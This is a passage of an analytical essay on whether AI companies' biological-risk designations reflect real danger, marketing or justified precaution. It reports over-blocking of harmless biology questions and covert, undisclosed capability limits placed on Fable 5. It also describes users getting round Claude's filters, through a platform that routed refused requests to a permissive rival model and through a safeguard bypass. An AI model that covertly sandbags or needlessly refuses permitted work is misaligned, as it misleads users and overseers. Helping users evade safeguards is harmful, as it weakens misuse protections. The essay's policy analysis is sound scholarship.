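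The study also tested the models alone, which Anthropic's planning trial did not, and the models often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, novices with models averaged 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. A good part of the uplift therefore consists of people passing on answers that the model could have given by itself. The study is strong evidence that models contain this knowledge and that novices can get it out of them, but not that novices can then use it.

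The participants were poor judges of what they had been told. When people with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. Such overconfidence does little harm on a quiz, but someone could waste three weeks acting on a wrong answer.

The participants' starting points help explain the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues gave novices well-posed questions, mostly written by specialists. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what was going wrong and what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason strong benchmark scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. They also found that 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one, and that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

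Only 11% of participants in the computer study used Opus 4. The other main models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which had a designation. If uplift of this kind is enough to justify stricter protections, several developers should have applied them sooner. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, which they take as evidence that safeguards barely work. That figure is weak evidence about ASL-3, because so few participants used Opus 4, the model that had it.

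### Hands-on skill and infrastructure

Sceptics explain the laboratory result by arguing that biology depends on tacit knowledge, and that a chatbot cannot teach anyone to notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Chan and colleagues largely agree, concluding that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply on SecureBio's behalf that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that are easy to learn and skills that are very hard. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to causing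 harm need only the foundational skills, so a novice may never need an expert's judgement.

The laboratory trial provides a partial check on Jia and colleagues. In support of them, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 93% of the same group failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even with equipment and supplies provided. Basic skills seem learnable in weeks, but completing a sequence of them is still hard.

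Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. This is weaker support, because most of those people had teachers. The disagreement is about whether the easiest dangerous project is more like growing cells or more like the full sequence. Outsiders cannot check, because nobody can responsibly publish the details. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence on the technical obstacles to biological weapons is confidential, and that testing is often illegal because of the dangers.

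Another reply is that machines may do the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard, harmless DNA procedure. A human assistant told the model where everything was and passed on any error messages until the program ran. The robot then succeeded in all three attempts. This shows that a model can replace some manual skill if somebody has bought and set up the robot and chosen a well-documented procedure from a commercial kit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects further examples, including a system that guides laboratory workers through smart glasses, and an argument by Brent and McKelvey that 2025 models could already guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. It adds that none of this work demonstrates making a weapon from start to finish.

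The objection about infrastructure is different, because advice can't provide a freezer or a supplier's approval. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues more generally that information is one of many requirements for causing harm, and that all of them must be met. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier paper that introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, had already argued that automation and outsourcing may make the other requirements easier to meet, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. Anthropic makes a similar argument, citing the falling price of made-to-order DNA and the easy availability of standard kits.

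These replies are plausible, but the trials neither support nor undermine them. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they warn that their results do not show that anyone could complete a whole project independently. If acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory are the hardest steps for a novice, even a large uplift in laboratory work would add little to the risk of an attack, but if models also help with those steps, the trial understates the danger.

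### What the trial did to expert opinion

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people: 30 "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the beginners most, with medians of 30% and 40%, though the sample was small.

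The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

That is a modest response to a result that surprised most of them, but it is reasonable, because novices working in a lab are only one possible source of such an outbreak. The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by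 2030.

The median hides most of the disagreement among the initial estimates. A quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts.

Other surveys are vaguer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites one of 130 expert interviews in which about 76% expressed concern about the misuse of AI in biology. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand can be very concerned, so this figure is compatible with almost any view of the probability.

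### The misuse cases of September 2026

Trials show what people can do with a model under controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence of what some users have tried. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that, in Anthropic's view, could have supported the development of biological weapons.

| Research | Claude model | What the safety filters did |
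|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Not specified | Blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research papers |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models |
| How pox viruses evade immunity | Opus 5 | Did not block it |
| Venom molecules | Not specified | Largely let it proceed |
| Redesigned toxins | Not specified | Largely let it proceed |

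The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed work, which would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a system that used a rival's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

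In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu. The third involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, in state-supported programmes.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. The same experiments can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and the pox virus application aimed to weaken a virus. Much of the suspicion therefore rests on behaviour. The users hid their locations, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. But a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it at all, and people keep progress reports vague for many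 reasons, including ordinary official secrecy. Anthropic adds that researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic also selected these cases. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody outside the company can check how it chose the five cases or how it interpreted the messages. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it uses the cases to argue for the vetted-access programmes it already runs.

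Anthropic does not present the cases as a sign that a biological threat made worse by Claude is imminent. In its view, they show that people linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its controls. Retellings have been less precise. For example, the subtitle of a commentary by the physician Céline Gounder credits Anthropic with having "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats" (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). By Anthropic's account, the filters stopped the central request in only one of the five cases.

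### Scientists and novices

The 2025 designations rest on a claim about novices. None of the five cases tests that claim, because the people involved were working scientists who already had the training. At least some also had laboratories and colleagues. A virologist who gets a grant application in an hour has saved time, but presumably could have written one anyway.

Uplift for such people takes a different form. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields may be able to cross into a new one. State programmes may gain least in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a small improvement to their work could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner's. These concerns are the basis for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's Critical category. The five cases show that people with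 relevant skills want to use these models, but not how much the models helped, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without them. None of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

In the bird flu case, the filters that come with a designation kept an expert away from Anthropic's stronger models, although they were designed to stop novices. The researcher continued with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had left under ASL-2. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. If so, the decision to clear those two models held up reasonably well in this instance, although the estimate is the company's own.

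Better evidence about experts will be harder to get than evidence about novices. The trial co-author writing for METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. A study of experts would also need closer oversight, because the participants might produce something actually dangerous.

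## Marketing: what companies gain and lose by a designation

Trials have not established how much the designated models help novices, so readers still depend partly on the companies' own statements. Sceptics object that the companies profit from making those statements.

### The charge and its targets

The simplest version of the charge is that a warning works as an advertisement, because a model that might help someone build a weapon must be very capable, and customers pay for capable models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" while talking about cybersecurity products at an investor conference in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

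Other critics say that companies win favourable laws by stirring up fear. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, who accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Complex rules are hardest on small companies, and rules that require monitoring would be hardest on developers who publish their weights. But Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and complaining about state laws. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026, this time about Amodei's broader strategy as Anthropic's chief executive. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic in late 2025 of using fear to shut out open-source competitors,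 in a dispute about a cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Fortune (2025) reported that the question was about jobs when Huang said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it".

A third complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. LeCun said in 2023 that it distracted people from worker exploitation and data theft, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises the policy behind the designations. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and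 too little on problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

The best-known accusers were mostly not talking about biological warnings. The fullest attack on those warnings is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist in June 2026. The biologist calls Anthropic's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering", and worries that it will bring harsh regulation on a field that could save millions of lives. The biologist also argues that nearly all technology can do harm as well as good, and that Anthropic has not shown that its models make mass killing easier than other technologies do.

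The biologist also objects that outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's weapons-related tests, and so examined a public biology benchmark from the company instead, finding within an hour several questions that looked wrong. One asked which human organ some data came from, although the genes were apparently from a mouse. This is fair criticism of that benchmark but weak evidence about the weapons tests, many of which came from outside specialists such as SecureBio. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, but it does not depend on Anthropic having a commercial motive.

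Two pieces made a similar argument about biology before any company had made a designation. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) argues that early proposals, such as a ban on open-source language models, would have stifled innovation without addressing the biosecurity problem. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* criticizes Amodei's testimony on the subject for citing little evidence, and argues that AI is the wrong place in the chain of production to regulate.

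### Cheap talk, costly signals and statements against interest

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, true or false. A blog post that says "our model may be dangerous" is an example. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a driver where to turn. It is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the message is true.

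A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it would not pay someone for whom the message was false. A designation might qualify, because the company has to add protections as well as make a statement. Suppose that the publicity is worth *B* to the company, that the protections cost *C*, and that they would save the company *A* if the model really were dangerous. A company that is sure its model is harmless will designate it only if *B* is greater than *C*. A company that is sure its model is dangerous will designate it if *B* + *A* is greater than *C*. The designation therefore distinguishes the two companies only when

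*B* < *C* < *B* + *A*.

If publicity alone pays for the protections, a company will make the designation whether or not it believes in the danger, and readers learn nothing from it. If publicity doesn't cover the cost, the designation shows that the company takes the danger somewhat seriously. A company that gives the danger a probability *p* will pay for the protections when *p* is greater than (*C* − *B*) ÷ *A*, where *C* is the cost of the protections, *B* is the value of the publicity and *A* is the losses avoided if the danger is real. With invented figures of $60 million for *C*, $20 million for *B* and $10 billion for *A*, the company should act at any probability above 0.4%. A company can therefore sincerely make an expensive designation while thinking the danger is very unlikely.

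American courts have a related test. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but one exception covers statements against interest, which are so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them to be true. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify. "We cannot rule out that our product helps people make weapons" is only partly against a company's interest. It sounds damaging, but the company says in the same announcement that it has added its strongest protections, which makes it look responsible.

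Anthropic's admission about its contractor platforms fits the legal idea better. The Next Web reports that 133 million chats ran there without the biological filters. The admission hurt a company known for safety, and it is hard to see what Anthropic gained beyond a reputation for candour.

### What the protections cost

Extra AI systems have to read conversations, which uses computing power the company could otherwise sell. The company probably loses more by blocking people who have done nothing wrong.

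Anthropic kept the commercial loss from its May 2025 designation low. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the filters were meant to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. Perrigo writes in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying not to make Claude less helpful than its rivals. At the time, Claude brought in more than $2 billion a year.

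Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much tighter restrictions, blocking almost all biology questions even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a filter flags a question, the system passes it to a weaker model. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints within days of the launch that the model was refusing harmless questions. The anonymous biologist wrote that the filters caught questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The over-blocking "became a running joke", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

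In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related interruptions. The retrained filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic advises on its help page against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. Life scientists can instead apply to a verification programme that gives them access to other Claude models with looser safeguards. The programme takes up Anthropic's staff time, and the scientists give up some convenience and privacy.

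Turning away biologists is a sacrifice for Anthropic, since drug companies are valuable customers. But the broad filter cost it less than holding Fable 5 back until it had better filters, which Anthropic wrote would have delayed general access by weeks or months. With the broad filter, it could sell the model to everyone else.

The restrictions are also weak evidence about the novice threshold. Anthropic aimed many of them at advanced research that could help skilled people. This is the concern behind CB-2, and Anthropic had judged that the model did *not* cross that threshold. The company therefore made its most visible sacrifice in biology over a danger that its designations did not cover.

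Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much business companies have lost because of biological safeguards. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing by the company's standards and mentions several possible causes, including unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and Fable's data retention rules. Anthropic had begun storing all Fable conversations for 30 days, even for businesses to which it had promised no storage, and gave safety as the reason. That may have driven some customers away, but the rules address misuse of every kind, not only biological misuse.

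Warnings can also attract unwelcome government attention. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both models off for all its customers. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic understood the order to be about a method someone had used to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and find software flaws. The case therefore concerned hacking, but the anonymous biologist thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest.

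### What the companies gain

The most obvious gain is press coverage. A possible link to bioweapons can get a model launch an exclusive in TIME, whereas routine launches compete with many others for attention.

Investors are a more complicated audience. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Safety is "central to its brand", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The company was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and reportedly hoped for $2 trillion. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A month before the filing, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic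 defended its record partly by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities in biology.

In both cases Anthropic was advertising its own responsibility rather than the danger. Investors may well pay more for a careful company, but they have less reason to want a product that could cause a catastrophe. Morningstar advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit sales.

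The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on misuse that begins with cyberattacks and adds that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. A company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits later, so disclosure protects it, and these warnings should not be treated as confessions. Disclosure also has a drawback. The State of AI points out that a frank account of the danger gives plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a document to quote.

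Anthropic's reputation for caution has not visibly improved its standing with the US government, though the evidence comes from a dispute that was not about biology. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a divided appeals court let the label stand.

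### Caveats and headlines

If the designations are marketing, the companies should sound more alarming in interviews than in their technical reports. Kaplan's interview with TIME partly fits this prediction. He said that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". But he also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". TIME printed both remarks under a sober headline about stricter safeguards.

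Kaplan said in the interview that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models in the company's trials. This is true, but the article omits the important fact that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the model's help was not enough to produce a workable plan.

In July 2025 OpenAI's staff gave mixed messages about ChatGPT agent. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as writing that "the risk is very real" but that the company could not say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. Nolan also reports that Keren Gu, a safety researcher, said there was no definitive evidence. Yet Fortune wrote in its headline that the agent has "the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", and in the article it described the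 High category as meaning that the model *can* give novices meaningful help.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) omits even more of the uncertainty. Its first line says that the model "might" raise the risk, but the headline drops the "might". The article then quotes OpenAI's phrase about helping a novice to create severe biological harm, but leaves out OpenAI's statement in the same sentence that it lacked definitive evidence.

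Journalists were therefore responsible for some of the exaggeration, and the companies' caveats were public. But a company's press office knows that headlines tend to exaggerate, and a sceptic can fairly say that it benefits from the exaggeration without having to write it. The pattern recurred in September 2026 with the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which includes Anthropic's admission that it did not know whether anyone meant to turn the main example into a weapon.

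Anthropic's product announcements are better evidence for the sceptics. In its June 2026 system card, the company was unsure whether Mythos 5, and so Fable 5, had passed the novice threshold. It was more definite in August, when an announcement about Fable 5's filters, written for customers, said the company's assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. A week later, in a new Risk Report summarised on the trading site Webull, the company went back to acting "as though" its models had crossed the threshold, and rated the risk from known weapons low.

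### The GPT-2 precedent

Sceptics often point to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release in full. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on the blog Tech Trenches, links that episode to Anthropic's recent warnings through Amodei. He was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. The interviewer also put to him the cynic's view that Anthropic's mission is "all marketing".

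In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November, and by later standards GPT-2 was very weak. The case shows that people in this industry have overestimated a model's danger before, which should raise a reader's estimate of how often they warn about harmless models. It is much weaker evidence about motive, since a cautious company would also be wrong sometimes.

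The comparison is also awkward for the companies. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, but Anthropic put Opus 4 on sale the day it announced the designation. A company gives up less by issuing a warning at launch than by delaying the launch. According to Stratechery, cynics similarly ask why, if Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public in April 2026, Anthropic sold a version of Mythos two months later. Anthropic answers that Fable 5, the version it sold, has much stronger safeguards.

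### Checking the predictions

Whether a company is motivated by marketing or by caution, it would be expected to announce its designations around product launches, because that is when it has to choose the protections. Timing and publicity therefore can't show which motive is at work, although the two explanations do differ in other predictions.

| Question | Marketing predicts | Caution predicts | What happened |
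|---|---|---|---|
| Are the protections real? | Mostly for show | Yes | Mostly real, with some serious gaps |
| Which models get a designation? | As many as possible | Any that tests cannot clear | Fewer than either predicts |
| Do rivals copy the idea? | Yes, since it sells | Only if they are worried | Some did |
| How do public statements compare with technical reports? | More alarming | Equally hedged | Sometimes more alarming |
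| What do investors hear? | The danger, prominently | The same as everyone else | A rather muted account |

The second row is the most revealing. In June 2026, Anthropic could have announced that Mythos 5 was the first model in the world to cross CB-2. It had enough doubt to justify that designation but declined to make it. OpenAI likewise kept o3 below High when its scores could have supported a designation. These decisions count heavily against the idea that companies exaggerate danger whenever they can to sell models. They fit a company that makes a designation when it already has the protections and can afford them, whereas a purely cautious company would have designated both models.

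The evidence on regulatory capture differs by company. OpenAI designated its own models but also published an open-weight model in August 2025. In July 2026 it signed Huang's letter in support of open weights, after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company trying to outlaw open models would be unlikely to sign it. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei instead asked for action on advanced chips, a crackdown on training models on a rival's outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but mandatory tests would be easier for a company that already runs them. That same month, Huang suggested, without naming anyone, that some companies want "regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

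A designation gives people an argument against open models, whether or not the company intends it. If Opus 4 needed filters and monitoring, then releasing an equally capable model that anyone can run without them looks reckless. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* starts from Anthropic's announcement for this reason. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered, Amodei called the claim that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie".

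The clearest case of a safety measure that also protected Anthropic from competitors concerned AI development, not biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for developing rival AI models in ways users could not see. The system card explained that the company did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then made the limits visible to users but did not remove them.

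### Reasons to understate the danger

A company can also have reasons to keep quiet about a worrying result, which may delay a release, frighten customers or bring in regulators. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic toned down its warnings for investors, the audience with the most money, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

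WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, contains a statement that is open to both suspicions. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could not say the same of its current models. A company that wanted to exaggerate would not play down its first designated model, but one that wanted to promote its newest models would happily contrast them with the old ones. (The statement concerns experts, so it does not withdraw what Anthropic said about novices in 2025.)

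These incentives matter most where protections are expensive or unfinished, as they were for CB-2 but not for ASL-3. A reader who suspects commercial bias therefore has more reason to doubt a company's reassurances about the higher thresholds than its warnings about the lower one. The incentive to keep quiet may grow once a designation has legal consequences.

### Why a motive does not settle the matter

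If Anthropic profits from a warning about biological risk, it might have given the warning even if the risk were not real. This makes the warning weaker evidence, but the warning may still be true, and the way to find out is to test the model.

Even so, a designation would be evidence of *safety* only if companies designated harmless models more often than dangerous ones. If they designated 75% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones, for example, a designation would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 8%. Companies could produce this pattern by hiding their most alarming results, but there is no sign they have done so with the novice threshold.

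Sincerity does not fully answer the charge of marketing either, because people can honestly overrate a danger when doing so suits them. Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, insisted that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt", though he meant fears of superintelligence rather than of biological weapons. Stratechery agrees that Anthropic believes what it says about safety, but finds this more worrying than cynicism because the belief keeps leading to decisions that are good for business. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, declines to call the warnings marketing because that would be a claim about intentions, which outsiders cannot see.

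The sceptics have interests too. Axios notes that Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips if governments leave AI alone. LeCun has since founded an open-source AI company, AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in a single day, according to TechCentral.ie. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review from 2024, had co-authors from the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out. Those ties are a reason to check the review's reading of the evidence, just as Anthropic's share offering is a reason to check its system cards. But the studies that the review cites did find little uplift from the models of the time, regardless of who wrote the review.

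## Caution: when acting without proof is justified

A precaution can be a good decision even if a company takes it for commercial reasons or it turns out to have been unnecessary. An airline that grounds a plane after the pilot hears an odd noise, and then finds nothing wrong, has lost some money but hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, Anthropic could have been right to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 even if the model was harmless. The decision was right if the protections' expected benefits outweighed their drawbacks, given what the company knew at the time.

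### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner set out the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

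Anthropic wastes computing power and blocks some legitimate biology if it protects a harmless model, but people may die if it clears a dangerous one. If clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, Anthropic should clear a model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%, so it could be right to protect a model even when it is 95% sure the model is harmless.

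Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on limited evidence. Still, a statement like "We think there is a 5% chance" would tell legislators more than a designation, which mixes what a company believes with how much it fears being wrong. The 2025 announcements gave no such figure.

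In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting a borderline slide as cancer lowers the chance of missing a real hazard but raises the chance of a false alarm.

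AI companies also err on the side of caution when they score tests. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers, and Anthropic reported the best of Opus 4's five attempts. Both are defensible ways to avoid missing a danger. But the companies are cautious again when they make decisions based on these scores, so a reader who takes both the scores and the decisions at face value will overestimate the danger.

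### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence, though people use the name for several rules. The weak version holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for putting off protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992, takes this form, but covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and only "cost-effective measures". The strong version forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, comes close to this by putting the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

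In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein develops the standard objection that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because doing nothing also carries risks. It would forbid releasing Opus 4, because nobody could prove that doing so was safe. It would also forbid withholding the model, because a biologist might have used it to speed up work on a vaccine, and releasing it with filters, because the filters might block that same biologist. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

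Anthropic's 2025 policy used the same burden of proof as the strong version of the precautionary principle, but it did not automatically ban a model that Anthropic could not clear. Anthropic could still release the model with ASL-3 protections. If those protections weren't ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Only if these also failed would it withdraw the model from sale or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. Sunstein's objection has little force against a rule like this, which imposes moderate restrictions instead of a ban. The rule is sensible if the burden of those restrictions is small compared with the harm they prevent.

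### An example with numbers

Protections are worth their cost when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance in a given year that someone uses the unprotected model to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, *L* is the loss from that catastrophe, *s* is the share of the risk that the protections remove, and *C* is the protections' yearly cost, including the value of any research they block.

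To use invented figures, suppose the loss is $200 billion and the protections halve the risk at a cost of $50 million a year. They are then worth having if *p*, the annual probability of the loss without them, is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

A company might arrive at a *p* of 0.1% by estimating a 10% chance that the model would significantly help a novice and, if it would, a 1% chance each year that someone succeeds in using it for an attack. The second figure is low because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, a barrier that OpenAI has described as real but not absolute. At 0.1%, the protections are worth their cost even though the model is probably harmless, because they prevent an expected loss of $100 million a year for $50 million.

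| Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected loss prevented | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | No |
| 0.05% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Yes |
| 10% | $10 billion | Yes |

A company that puts the chance at 0.1% makes the same decision as one that puts it at 10%, so an outsider who sees only the decision learns, at most, that the company thinks the chance is above 0.05%. The outsider learns even less if the company has already built the protections, because if switching them on costs only $10 million, a chance of 0.01% is enough to justify it.

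A sceptic may object that a large enough loss can make any precaution look worthwhile, and that nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. OpenAI concedes part of this in a footnote to its framework, saying that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The best way to prevent misuse of the calculation is to count the costs of precautions as thoroughly as the losses they might prevent. If the filters also delayed medical research worth $200 million a year, the protections in the example would cost $250 million, and a 0.1% chance would no longer justify them.

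Protections may also be worth their cost to society but not to the company. If the company would bear only $10 billion of the $200 billion loss and cares only about its own finances, *p* would have to be above 1% to justify the protections, compared with 0.05% for society.

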